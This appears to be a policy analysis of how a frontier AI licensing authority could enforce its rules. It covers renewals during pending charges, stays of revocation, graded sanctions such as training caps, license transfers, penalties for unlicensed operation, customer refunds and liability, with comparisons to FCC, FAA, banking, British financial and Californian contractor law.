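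A formal charge justifies adding conditions to a renewal, because an official has put the alleged facts in writing, but it doesn't justify refusal, because nobody independent has tested the charge. A short renewal is usually more cautious than leaving the application undecided. Under the federal default, a timely application keeps the old license in force on its old terms, so the authority gets no new safeguards while it waits. The Administrative Procedure Act also requires agencies to decide license applications "within a reasonable time", so the developer could sue over a long delay. Short renewals have a drawback too, since a developer with three months of permission will struggle to sign customers to year-long contracts.

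During an appeal, it is better for the authority to wait before deciding the renewal application. Granting it would contradict the authority's own decision under appeal, and refusing it could leave the developer without a license even if it wins.

### Notice and a chance to fix the problem

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to give a license holder written notice and an "opportunity to demonstrate or achieve compliance" before starting proceedings to revoke or suspend the license. A developer can therefore respond by showing that it complied all along or by fixing the problem. In *Blackwell College of Business v. Attorney General* (1971), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled against immigration officials who had withdrawn a school's approval to enroll foreign students without giving it a proper chance to correct its faults.

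A licensee loses the right to notice and cure if the violation was willful. The Act doesn't define the word and courts have read it differently, so an AI statute should choose a definition. In *Goodman v. Benson* (1961), a case about a trader who exceeded limits on commodity speculation, a federal appeals court counted careless disregard of the law as willful. In *Capitol Packing v. United States* (1965), another appeals court required an intentional misdeed, or neglect of a known duty so gross that it amounts to one. If a developer's staff forgot to extend the required access controls to a new server and nobody checked, that might be willful under the first reading but not the second.

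The exception for public health, interest or safety could apply in every case, since every frontier AI license exists to protect public safety. A drafter could limit it to dangers that would grow during the repair period. Unsecured weights would qualify, because a thief could copy them in that time, but a late report usually wouldn't.

The Act's notice-and-cure requirement also covers only withdrawal, suspension, revocation and annulment, although its definition of licensing includes renewals, denials and new conditions (5 U.S.C. 551(9)). Read literally, the requirement lets an authority wait for a license to expire and then refuse to renew it over a fault that the developer never had a chance to fix. The developer would also have to prove that it deserved renewal, whereas the authority bears the burden of proof in a revocation case. The AI statute should therefore require the same notice,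 and place the same burden of proof on the authority, whenever the authority refuses renewal because of an alleged violation.

A right to cure can let developers break each rule once without penalty. To prevent that, the statute could allow only one cure for the same kind of violation every two years and let the authority fine the developer even after a successful cure. Some violations can't be cured. A developer that published weights without permission can't take them back, so the authority should be able to bring charges immediately.

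Deciding whether a developer's repair worked may take technical skill that a hearing officer lacks. The July text of the FRONTIER Act bill, posted on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, calls for procedures to form expert panels that would advise on revoking an independent verification organization's license. A similar panel could check a developer's repairs.

### When a revocation takes effect

An appeal doesn't normally stop a federal agency's order. The agency can postpone the order itself, or a court can issue a stay, which pauses it until the judges have decided the case. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon, wanted to stay in the United States while a court considered his appeal against deportation. The Supreme Court told judges to weigh four factors when they consider a stay:

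- whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to win
- whether the applicant will suffer irreparable harm without a stay
- whether a stay would substantially injure others involved in the case
- where the public interest lies.

In deciding whether to grant a stay, a court gives the most weight to whether the applicant is likely to succeed on the merits and whether the applicant will suffer irreparable harm without a stay. The other two factors, harm to other parties and the public interest, merge when the government is the opposing party. Even an applicant facing irreparable harm has no right to a stay.

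A developer seeking a stay would find it difficult to show that it is likely to win a dispute over technical evidence, because judges tend to defer to an agency's experts. Its chances would be better if the agency had skipped a required step. Irreparable harm can also be difficult to show. In *Wisconsin Gas v. FERC* (1985), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that lost money counts only if the loss threatens the existence of the business. A start-up with one model could meet that test more easily than a developer owned by a large technology company. The court would consider harm to hospitals and other customers as part of the public interest, and the government would cite the danger in response.

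In Germany, a challenge to an administrative order normally suspends it automatically. The authority can order immediate enforcement if the public interest requires it, but must give written reasons, and a court can restore the suspension. Under US aviation law, a challenge also suspends the order, except in emergencies.

An automatic stay of revocation during an appeal protects a developer from losing its business to a mistake and spares courts a hurried argument. But a developer with a hopeless case would also appeal to gain time. If the appeal took a year, the developer could train a new generation of models under a license the authority had already revoked. Without a stay, a developer that won after a year would regain the right to sell a model that few people still wanted.

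Applying revocation to new training before existing services limits the damage from either kind of error. New training would stop immediately, while existing services would continue for 30 days. The developer would have to request a stay within the first 10 days, and the court would have to rule before the 30 days ended. The authority could shorten the 30-day period if the danger came from the model already in service.

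The authority may also want the developer to appeal within the agency before going to court. Under *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), an agency subject to the Administrative Procedure Act can insist on an internal appeal only if a statute requires one, or if the agency's own rules require one and suspend the order in the meantime. A drafter who wants a revocation to take effect during a mandatory internal appeal therefore has to put the appeal requirement in the statute.

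### How US broadcasting regulators have used renewals

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has a particular reason to delay renewals during an investigation. It can generally fine a station only for violations in the past year or the current license term, so renewing a license can prevent fines for older violations. For years it delayed the renewals of stations that faced indecency complaints, and some stations got renewed by agreeing to extend the time limit. An AI statute can avoid such bargaining by keeping old violations punishable after renewal.

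The FCC has also granted one- or two-year renewals to stations that were off the air for much of their license term, which let it check on them again soon. In 2020, it settled with six large radio companies that had failed to keep proper records of political advertising. The companies agreed to compliance plans and regular reports, paid no fine, and kept their stations.

A more troubling case began on April 28, 2026, when the FCC ordered Disney's eight ABC stations to apply for renewal within a month, though their licenses were not due to expire until 2028 at the earliest and 2031 at the latest. The day before the order, President Trump had called for ABC to fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. According to TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026), the FCC relied on a rule that lets it demand an early application when this is "essential to the proper conduct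 of an investigation". It was investigating whether Disney's diversity policies broke discrimination law.

ABC objected that the FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than 50 years and that the company had already given investigators over 11,000 pages (TV Tech, *ABC Blasts FCC Early Station Renewal Demand as `Unconstitutional Retaliation’*). FCC chairman Brendan Carr said Disney filed the applications only after the agency told the company its earlier answers were "disingenuous, deficient and improper" (Los Angeles Times, *ABC files applications 'under protest' for early renewal of TV station licenses*, 2026).

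Disney sued in August. On November 25, Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the early renewals after finding that Disney was likely to prove retaliation for protected speech. Laughing Place's *Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses* reports that she didn't find the FCC's explanation credible. She also found that the threat had already changed ABC's decisions, including its decision to show an interview with a political candidate on YouTube instead of television. The ruling is preliminary, and the FCC can continue its other investigations.

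The ABC stations' licenses were in doubt for almost seven months before a judge blocked the FCC's review. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, was therefore too optimistic when she called the agency a "paper tiger whose threats crumble when challenged" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). An AI developer whose license was in doubt might change how its model answered questions about the president. An AI authority should be able to demand documents and inspect computers directly, with penalties for refusal, so that it never needs to call in a license early to get information.

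### Consent orders

Bank regulators settle many cases through consent orders. The bank agrees to make specific changes, usually without admitting wrongdoing, and keeps its charter. The order is normally public, and regulators can fine the bank for violating it.

These orders can also restrict growth. Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and in February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its management. The Fed lifted the limit in June 2025. In October 2024, TD Bank's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. Its regulator capped the assets of the group's US banks and let them stay open.

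Consent orders would suit many AI cases, because a developer knows its own systems and can often propose a better repair than the authority could. But a developer whose license expires in three weeks may agree to any terms, even ones unrelated to the matter under review. TV Tech reports that Verizon, Paramount and other companies made a similar concession when they agreed to end diversity efforts to get the FCC's approval for mergers.

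Outsiders may also distrust such deals. Several advocacy groups and ABC viewers asked the FCC to deny the stations' renewals if Disney made a deal to keep them, according to Law360's *ABC Viewers Seek License Denials If Disney Cuts FCC Deal*. An AI statute could require the authority to publish a proposed order for two weeks of comment and to limit the order's terms to the charged violation. The order should also state the inspection or test that will end it, so the developer knows what it must achieve.

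### The cap on Boeing's production

After the 737 MAX 9 panel blowout of January 2024, the FAA (2024) told Boeing that it would allow no increase in 737 MAX production until the company had fixed its quality problems. This limited output to 38 planes a month. The FAA could instead have moved to suspend Boeing's permission to build planes.

The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) describes the other measures the agency took alongside the cap. A six-week audit found faults in Boeing's manufacturing controls and parts storage. The agency gave Boeing 90 days to propose fixes and put more inspectors in the factories, and its senior officials met with the company every week. FAA inspectors also issued the airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX themselves. In September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the agency and the company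 alternating weeks.

The FAA raised the limit to 42 planes a month in October 2025 after reviewing Boeing's production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). In May 2026 it supported a rise to 47, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. By September, slow wing production was delaying Boeing's effort to hold that rate, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. Boeing hopes to reach 52 a month in 2027.

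It is hard to say how much the cap itself achieved. Newsday notes that production fell well below the limit in 2024 because of investigations and a strike, so the cap may not have restricted Boeing for much of that year. But the cap gave the FAA a penalty it could keep in place for 21 months and relax in steps. The agency could hardly have kept the factories closed for that long, because Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets.

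### Whether a threat to revoke is credible

The leading AI developers may also be too important to shut down, at least all at once. If thousands of businesses and some government departments rely on one company's models, its executives can guess that the authority will not revoke a license covering everything the company does, so the threat of revocation will deter them very little.

A hypothetical developer would save $500 million by neglecting security and lose $50 billion if the authority revoked its license. If its executives put the chance of revocation at 0.5 percent, the expected loss is $250 million, so neglect still looks profitable. A training cap that cost the company $2 billion would deter it better if they put the chance of the cap at 50 percent, because the expected loss would then be $1 billion. These invented figures show why a moderate penalty can deter more than a severe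 one if the authority is much more likely to impose it.

An AI authority would probably have more power than the comparison with Boeing suggests. Boeing had more than 6,200 commercial planes on order at the end of April 2026, and airlines that ordered a new 737 MAX would have to wait until the 2030s. A limit on production therefore delayed many of Boeing's sales but did not eliminate them. Many of an AI developer's customers could switch to a competitor within weeks, so a cap on new models would cost the developer more. Revocation would also do less harm to the public if several competitors sold similar models, although switching hospitals and other essential services to another model would still take time.

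Recent events suggest that a government can stop part of a leading developer's work. The June 2026 export order took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days while the older ones stayed in service, and OpenAI paused its own frontier training twice that year, but neither company had to close. A regulator can therefore credibly threaten to halt new training or withdraw one model, but probably not to revoke a leading developer's whole license, except after a disaster or a serious deception.

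Anderljung and colleagues argue that developers should choose among several responses to a risk assessment, from releasing the model without restrictions to not releasing it, and that releasing it with extra safeguards is often the right choice. An authority could grade its sanctions similarly.

| Sanction | Example of a violation | When the sanction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Written notice with a deadline | An incident report arrives two days late | The developer shows that it has fixed its reporting |
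| Fine | A second report is late within a year | The developer pays |
| Inspector on site | Staff switch off required monitoring for a week | The inspector finds three months of complete logs |
| Cap on training | The developer keeps weights on an unsecured server | An audit finds the storage secure |
| Withdrawal of one model | The developer releases it without the required tests | The model passes the tests |
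| Revocation | Executives hide dangerous test results from the authority | A new application succeeds |

The FRONTIER Act provides few enforcement options between daily fines and emergency orders. Disobeying an emergency order carries a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The office's summary describes no power for the government to cap a developer's training over an ordinary breach.

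A training cap could forbid any run larger than the developer's biggest so far. It should also limit total computation each month, or the developer could keep improving its models through a series of smaller runs. Better algorithms would still let the developer get more from the same computation, so the authority should repeat its capability tests while the cap is in force.

A graded scale of sanctions could favor the largest companies if the authority revoked small developers' licenses but imposed only a cap on large companies for the same violations. The statute should tie each sanction to the seriousness of the violation and require the authority to explain any departure.

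### Surrendering the license or moving the model

A developer that expects to lose its case could give up its license. The authority would then have no license to revoke and might drop the case, which would let the developer reapply with no finding on its record.

In many licensed professions in California, a holder can't end a disciplinary case by letting a license expire, or by surrendering it without the licensing board's written consent, as long as the license could still be restored (Business and Professions Code, section 118). Federal banking law similarly lets regulators bring cases against bank officers for up to six years after they leave. An AI statute should let the authority finish its case after a surrender and consider the result in any later application. A developer that really wants to leave the business could admit the facts to close the case quickly, but it would still have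 to guard its model weights.

The developer could also transfer the model to a sister company with a clean record. The FCC generally refuses to approve the sale of a station while a case about the owner's fitness is open, a policy the appeals court in Washington recognized in *Jefferson Radio v. FCC* (1964). Without this policy, an owner about to lose a license could sell it at full price. The FCC makes an exception for bankrupt stations if the proceeds go to innocent creditors and the people accused of misconduct gain little or nothing. The same exception would help a failed AI developer's creditors without rewarding its executives.

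The FRONTIER Act is vulnerable to this kind of transfer. Its emergency orders would still apply to a model transferred to an affiliate, but its ordinary duties apply to a "frontier developer", which the July text defines as the company that trained the model or began training it. An affiliate that only received the weights and sold access might have none of those duties. Counting an affiliate's revenue toward the developer's size tier doesn't make the affiliate a frontier developer. The bill's definition of an affiliate also mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, presumably by mistake.

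The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written consent before anyone transfers a nuclear license, whether directly or through a change of control. An AI statute could likewise require the regulator's written consent for any transfer of a licensed model's weights or of control over the developer. The recipient would need its own license, and any open charges and special conditions would move with the model.

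### A charge 60 days before the license ends

In this hypothetical case, a developer's one-year license ends on December 31, and it applied for renewal on September 2. On October 2, an inspector finds a copy of the developer's model weights on a server without the encryption that the license requires. The authority sends a written notice giving the developer 14 days to fix the problem, and the developer encrypts the server in three. Investigators then find messages in which a manager postponed the encryption in July to save time. The violation now looks willful, so the repair no longer prevents a charge. The authority files the charge on November 1, 60 days before the license ends.

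The authority renews the license for 120 days, on the conditions that an outside inspector checks the encryption every week and that the developer trains no model larger than its largest so far. Refusing the renewal would shut the developer down over an unproven charge, while a full renewal would add no safeguards. If the authority did nothing, the old license would continue on its existing terms.

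| Date | What happens | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| November 1 | The authority files the charge | Everything the old license allows |
| January 1 | The short renewal begins | Keep its services running and train up to the cap |
| March 1 | Last day for the hearing officer to rule, 120 days after the charge | After a revocation, keep existing services running but train nothing new |
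| March 31 | Last day for the court to rule on a stay | With a stay, whatever the court allows; without one, only what the wind-down rules allow |
| April 30 | The short renewal ends | Nothing that needs a license, unless the authority has renewed it or the law has extended it |

If the hearing officer clears the developer, the authority should grant the rest of the one-year term, to December 31, and lift the conditions. If the officer finds a willful violation but no sign that anyone copied the weights, revocation would be excessive. A large fine and a year of weekly inspections would fit better.

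If the authority revoked the license anyway and the court granted a stay on March 31, the short renewal would still run out 30 days later, probably long before the court decided the appeal. The statute should therefore extend a short renewal, with its conditions, for as long as a stay is in force.

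## What legal status unlicensed operation should have

A developer whose license has passed its end date can still operate lawfully if the law has continued the license or a court has paused its loss. Unlicensed operation covers anyone else who trains, deploys or uses a covered model without a current license, as well as license holders who go beyond what their license allows. A single statutory penalty for all of them would be simple, but it would cover people who have little in common.

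### Five kinds of unlicensed operator

- A start-up trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and never applies for a license. It may be hiding from the authority, or its engineers may have miscounted.
- An established developer files its renewal application 18 days late, and its license lapses before anyone at the company notices.
- A developer keeps selling its model after the authority has refused to renew its license, because it thinks the refusal was wrong.
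- A developer receives an order suspending its license and ignores it.
- A developer with a license to train a model with up to 3 × 10^26 operations continues the run to 10^27.

The best reason to treat an operator who forgot a deadline the same as one who defied an order is that the danger comes from the model. Thieves who steal the weights can do the same harm in either case. A single rule also saves the authority from arguing about motives while the model is running.

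But blame is a poor guide to danger in these cases. Inspectors visited the late filer within the past year and know where it keeps its weights. The start-up may have made an honest mistake, but inspectors know nothing about it. The authority should therefore be able to stop any of the five without proving what anyone knew. Punishment is a separate matter, because penalties work by changing decisions, and the late filer never decided to operate unlicensed.

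Under British financial law, a firm that does regulated business without authorization commits a crime. Under section 20 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, an authorized firm that exceeds its permission breaks a regulator's requirement, but it generally commits no offense and its contracts stay valid. Some consumer credit business is an exception.

That leniency makes sense for a bank that sells a product its license doesn't cover, since the regulator already supervises the bank. It would be too generous to a developer that trained a model three times larger than its license allowed, because nobody has assessed the larger model. An AI license could mark a few limits as critical, such as those on the size of a training run and the release of weights. A developer that exceeded a critical limit would count as unlicensed, while one that broke any other condition would face the milder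 sanctions for ordinary violations.

### What an operator has to have known

Under 18 U.S.C. 1960, a person who knowingly runs a money transmitting business without a required state license can go to prison for up to five years, "whether or not the defendant knew that the operation was required to be licensed". The prosecutor must still show that the defendant knew what the business did. In 2001, Congress replaced an earlier version that covered only businesses intentionally operated without a license.

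*One-hour Money Laundering*, a law journal article, notes that the statute covers informal transfer networks and online services such as PayPal as well as storefront businesses. It also notes that one commentator predicted in 2002 that the statute would become the new "prosecutor's darling". In April 2025, the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring such licensing charges in cases about digital assets unless the defendant knew of the licensing requirement and willfully violated it. A later memo could reverse that policy, so drafters of an AI licensing law who want knowledge of the law to matter should say so in the statute itself.

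The Supreme Court has allowed convictions without knowledge of the law when the activity is obviously dangerous. In *United States v. International Minerals* (1971), a company shipped acid without the required description on its shipping papers. The Court held that anyone who knows they are handling dangerous materials should expect regulation, so ignorance of the rule was no defense. But in *Staples v. United States* (1994), it held that a man could not be guilty of possessing an unregistered machine gun unless he knew that his rifle could fire automatically.

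The same combination would suit a developer that has never held a license. The prosecutor should have to prove that the developer knew its training run would pass the threshold, or consciously ignored the risk that it would. The prosecutor shouldn't also have to prove that the developer knew about the licensing duty, because any developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run has lawyers. A U.S. Senate bill on AI chatbots uses similar wording. It would fine people up to $250,000 per offense for making a chatbot available "knowing or with reckless disregard" that it produces certain sexual content for minors.

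The late filer should not face a criminal charge unless it keeps operating after a written warning. A drafter who wants a broad offense could instead add a defense. Section 23 of the British Act, as Parliament passed it, sets a maximum of two years in prison for unauthorized business, but provides a defense for anyone who "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence". Nottingham City Council's *Due diligence*, a guide for local businesses, explains that such defenses require both a system for obeying the law and a way of checking that people follow that system. A developer with a renewal calendar and two people responsible for it might qualify, but one that relied on a single employee's memory would not.

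Companies cannot go to prison, so the offense should also cover executives who took part. Professional Paraplanner's *FCA v Skinner* reports that a British court can order restitution from a person "knowingly concerned" in a breach, even if that person reasonably believed that an exemption made the activity lawful. That rule is sensible for returning money, but imprisoning someone for such a mistake would be too harsh.

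A developer that disagrees with a refusal to renew can ask a court to pause the refusal. Its disagreement shouldn't excuse operating unlicensed in the meantime, or developers could ignore any refusal by disputing it. If the developer later wins, the authority should refund any fines for keeping existing services running but not those for new training, which could have waited.

Defying a suspension deserves the heaviest penalty, because the developer has received an order and knows exactly what it must stop doing. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would punish willful violation of an emergency order with up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both. Willfully operating a nuclear reactor without a license can also bring 10 years in prison under the Atomic Energy Act.

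Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could review only final orders, so a defendant might stand trial for defying a provisional order that had lapsed before any judge examined it. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court held that if an agency's decision is an essential part of a crime, the defendant must have had some meaningful chance to get it reviewed. Letting the defendant challenge the order at trial would fix this flaw.

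| Operator | What a civil fine should require | What a crime should require |
|---|---|---|
| Never licensed | Only that it operated | Knowing that the run would pass the threshold, or ignoring the risk |
| Lapsed by oversight | Only that it operated, with a reduced fine for the first two weeks | Continuing after a written warning |
| Refused renewal | Only that it operated after any permitted wind-down | Knowing of the refusal |
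| Defying a suspension | Receiving the order and disobeying it | Disobeying it on purpose |
| Exceeding its license | Only that it went over a limit | Knowingly or recklessly exceeding a critical limit |

### How large the proposed fines are

Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of more than $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day.

| Rule | Fine | Compared with revenue of $178 million a day |
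|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, operating without a current disclosure statement | $10,000 a day | 0.006% |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violations | Up to $1 million a day | Up to 0.6% |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million a day | At least 0.6% |
| FRONTIER Act, violating an emergency order | Up to $10 million a day | Up to 5.6% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ignoring an order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to 11% |
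| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Up to 3% of annual turnover | Up to $1.95 billion, or 11 days' revenue |

The fine in the first row is for breaking the FRONTIER Act rule that most resembles a licensing requirement. Under that rule, a large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. Each day of violation would cost this developer about five seconds' revenue. The government might try to claim the Act's general penalty of up to $1 million instead, since it also covers the section containing the rule, but courts usually prefer the more specific provision.

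The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, requires a developer to take part in the Energy Department's testing program and hand over the code, training data or weights that the department requests. Once it has done so, it may deploy the model, whatever the test results. Press accounts describe a stricter requirement. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes the bill's fine as $1 million for every day that a tool operates "without government clearance", and Reason (2025) says that models would need approval before deployment.

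The fine is stricter than press reports suggest, because the bill sets $1 million a day as the minimum, with no maximum, and doesn't require proof of fault. The bill doesn't specify who would impose the fine or how to decide on a larger one. It counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use as a developer. A ten-person company that adapted a large open model and failed to join the program would therefore owe at least $365 million after a year. For a company with billions in revenue, the same fine would be a minor expense.

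A minimum that high might also be unconstitutional in some cases. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveler had failed to report $357,144 in cash that he was taking out of the country. The Supreme Court held that taking all of it would violate the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines because it would be grossly disproportionate to a reporting offense. A small company fined for a missed filing could make the same argument. The bill has had no recorded votes, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, although Senator Marsha Blackburn joined as a cosponsor in March 2026.

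The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher, for an intentional or negligent violation. This maximum rises with the size of the company, but it lags behind current revenue in an industry that grows this fast. If a developer took in $10 billion last year and now takes in $178 million a day, the maximum fine is $300 million, less than two days' revenue.

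### How the chance of detection changes the fine

Revenue is a convenient yardstick, but a developer deciding whether to break the law will compare the fine with the extra profit. Suppose that an unlicensed model would add $20 million a day in profit, and that the authority has a probability p of catching the developer and then fines it for every day of the violation. The developer loses on average only if

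p × daily fine > $20 million.

A one-time fine, by contrast, doesn't grow with the length of the violation. If the maximum fine is $1.95 billion, the developer's expected loss is at most p × $1.95 billion, and its profit exceeds that loss after enough days.

| Chance of detection | Daily fine that cancels the profit | Days until profit exceeds the expected one-time fine |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 million | 98 |
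| 50% | $40 million | 49 |
| 10% | $200 million | 10 |

On these figures, fines of $1 million or $10 million a day would not deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the necessary fine would be more than its entire daily revenue. A one-time fine deters short violations better than long ones, since a developer that has already earned more than the maximum fine faces no further fine for continuing. The numbers are invented, and a real developer would also worry about its reputation and government contracts, which may matter more to it than any of these fines.

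The chance of detection depends on the activity. A company that sells access to a model has to advertise it, so the authority will nearly always notice. Finding a secret training run is much harder. A fine modestly above the profit could therefore be enough to deter unlicensed sales, but deterring unlicensed training would take a multiple of the profit. The fine should also run from the first day of the violation. If it ran only from the day the authority sent a notice, the developer would pay nothing for the time before it was caught.

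Raising the fine soon stops helping, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A start-up with $50 million, fined $1 million a day, would reach that limit after 50 days. Doubling the chance of detection raises the expected fine as much as doubling the fine itself, so rewards for whistleblowers may achieve more than larger fines. The threat of prison for executives still works when the company has no money left.

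### Court orders and China's removal of unfiled services

To stop the model, the government usually needs an injunction, a court order that people can be jailed for disobeying, because a fine or prosecution doesn't shut the model down. A federal judge normally grants an injunction only if the applicant shows that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The FRONTIER Act would drop that condition for emergency orders. If the Attorney General showed that someone had violated an emergency order, or was about to, the judge would have to order compliance. The Act would also allow injunctions for ordinary violations, but it has no provision dropping the condition for them.

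An AI licensing statute could extend the stricter rule to anyone operating without a license, because the license exists to prevent harm that a court can't repair afterward. Innocent customers would then lose the service at once, so the judge should be able to follow the same staged timetable as for a lapsed license, which would give customers such as hospitals time to move to another supplier. That concession should not apply to a model that nobody has tested.

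China relies far more on stopping services than on fines. If a company offers a public generative AI service without the security assessment and filing that the 2023 interim measures require, and no other law sets a penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticize the company publicly and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which set up the filing system, the fines are only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or roughly $1,400 to $14,000. For services based abroad, the regulator can have Chinese networks block access.

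Other companies help enforce the measures. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese app store in August 2023, shortly before the measures took effect. Since 2024, services have had to display the name and filing number of the model they use, so customers and app store operators can see whether either is missing.

The Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against misuse of AI in April 2025, and unfiled services were among its first targets. By June it said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. That total includes products that broke other rules, such as tools for making fake images of people, so it doesn't show how many lacked a filing. This kind of enforcement works well against anything the public can download, but does little about training or internal use, which the filing rules don't cover. Customers get no warning and, under these measures, have no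 right to a refund.

### Contracts that the operator cannot enforce

Under sections 26 to 28 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a customer of an unauthorized firm can enforce the contract, but the firm can't. The customer can instead recover what it paid, with compensation for any loss from having parted with the money, but must then return what it received. A court can still let the firm keep the money or enforce the contract if that is "just and equitable", and it must consider whether the firm reasonably believed it was acting lawfully.

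If an 18-day lapse made all of the developer's contracts unenforceable, its customers could reclaim about $3.2 billion ($178 million × 18). At $1 million a day, the fine for the same lapse would be $18 million. Refunds are therefore a far stronger deterrent than most of the fines in the table, so the court's power to excuse an honest mistake is essential. A court would probably excuse the late filer, but it would have much less reason to excuse a developer that defied a suspension.

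The rule needs changes before it would suit AI. A customer can return shares to a broker but can't return a year of code that a model wrote, so a full refund could amount to free use of the model. A hospital's largest loss may be the cost of moving to another supplier, which the British formula doesn't cover because that loss doesn't come from having parted with money. Few people who pay $20 a month will sue, so the authority should be able to collect refunds on their behalf, as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can by asking a court for restitution.

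Section 27 covers contracts arranged through an unauthorized middleman. In one case, timeshare buyers owed a bank about £47 million on more than 1,400 loans arranged by a company that turned out to be unauthorized. The FCA, which decides such cases for consumer credit, agreed to validate the loans after the bank said it had not broken the rules intentionally. The title of a law firm's account, Birkett Long's *Timeshare credit agreements worth £47m may be unenforceable*, shows that the loans' status remained in doubt. An AI statute would face the same issue if a licensed cloud company sold access to another developer's unlicensed model. A public register of licenses would help, because a seller that had checked it could prove good faith.

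### California's harsher rule for contractors

Under section 7031 of California's Business and Professions Code, a contractor who lacks a required license can't sue for payment. Since *Assembly Bill No. 678* (2001), the customer can also sue to recover everything it has paid. The Supreme Court of California has stressed that the contractor must have held a license "at all times" while doing the work.

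*Judicial Council of Cal. v. Jacobs Facilities, Inc.* (2015) involved a license that lapsed by oversight, or close to it. A subsidiary of the Jacobs engineering group held a license when it began maintaining courthouses. The group then moved the staff to another subsidiary, obtained a license for that one and let the first license expire, but didn't transfer the contract until a year later. The appeals court found a violation and sent the case back for a hearing on whether the companies had substantially complied with the law. If they failed to prove that they had, they would owe all $18,331,911 they had received under the contract, including payments for the period before the license expired, according to *Performing Work with a Suspended CSLB License Costs Big*, a law firm's article.

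The difference matters for AI customers on long contracts. If a business pays $1 million for a year's access and the developer's license lapses for 18 days, a refund for those days would be about $49,000. Under California's rule, the business would get back the whole $1 million.

To prove substantial compliance, a contractor must have held a license before the work began, acted reasonably and in good faith to keep it, and moved promptly to fix the problem. Contractors also used to have to show that they did not know they were unlicensed when they started work, but the legislature removed that condition from 2017, according to the National Law Review. Even so, Reed (2021), in *Where Law Meets Equity*, writes that a brief disruption in a license can cause a contractor to lose both the money it is owed and its past earnings.

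The rule helps customers who have been cheated. *The license lie that sank a contractor* (Murai, 2026) describes a builder that lied about its insurance for injured workers to save its license, then lost $1.55 million in fees and the right to sue for payment. But the rule also helps customers who lost nothing. An earlier draft of the 2001 bill would have denied refunds to customers who knew the contractor had no license. That exclusion was removed, and a court later let such a customer recover everything, according to the law firm Tyson Mendes.

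Large customers have an incentive to search for old lapses. Porter Simon's *Contractor's License Glitch Means No Recovery Of Money Due* describes a hotel owner that had paid $144 million for a building finished in 2009. Years later, during a dispute over faulty windows, the owner learned that a merger had ended the builder's original license, and it sued to recover the full amount. California courts have since held that customers must bring these claims within a year of the work ending.

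An AI statute should limit refunds to the unlicensed period and set a similar deadline. If a business customer knew the model was unlicensed, the refund should go to the government so that neither the customer nor the developer is rewarded.

### Liability when the model causes harm

Someone injured by an unlicensed model may have no contract with anyone involved, so refunds wouldn't help them. They can sue for negligence, but the lack of a license doesn't prove that the developer was careless. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient became paralyzed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no medical license. New York's highest court held that the missing license was not evidence of negligence and that the patient had to show he had treated her without proper skill. The state's legislature later reversed that rule, so practicing medicine without authorization in New York now counts as evidence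 of negligence unless the defendant rebuts it.

The later rule would suit AI because it separates the five operators by what they failed to do. If a license had lapsed 18 days before an accident and the safeguards had not changed, the developer could show that the lapse made no difference. A start-up that had skipped every test would struggle to show that testing would have missed the danger. The rule is also fairer to victims, who have no access to the developer's records.

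Customers who built products on the model need protection, since they may be easier to sue than the developer. A company that checked the public register and stopped using the model when the license ended shouldn't be liable just because the model was unlicensed, though it should remain responsible for its own mistakes. Even a strict rule has limits, because a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer owns, and the developer's insurer may refuse to pay for deliberate lawbreaking.

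### Whether to license the model later or delete it

After the fines and refunds, the developer still has the model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let a developer that had skipped the testing program join late and then deploy its model. English planning law similarly lets someone who builds a house without permission apply for it afterward, though they may have to demolish the house if the council refuses. Robert Fidler, a farmer in Surrey, hid a mock-Tudor castle behind straw bales for four years, hoping the deadline for enforcement would pass. The courts ruled against him, and he had to pull it down.

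US regulators have ordered companies to delete AI models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with customers' photos without properly getting their consent. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete any algorithms built on data it had collected illegally from children. Both companies had built their models with data they had no right to use, whereas a model trained without a license may be identical to one that the authority would have approved.

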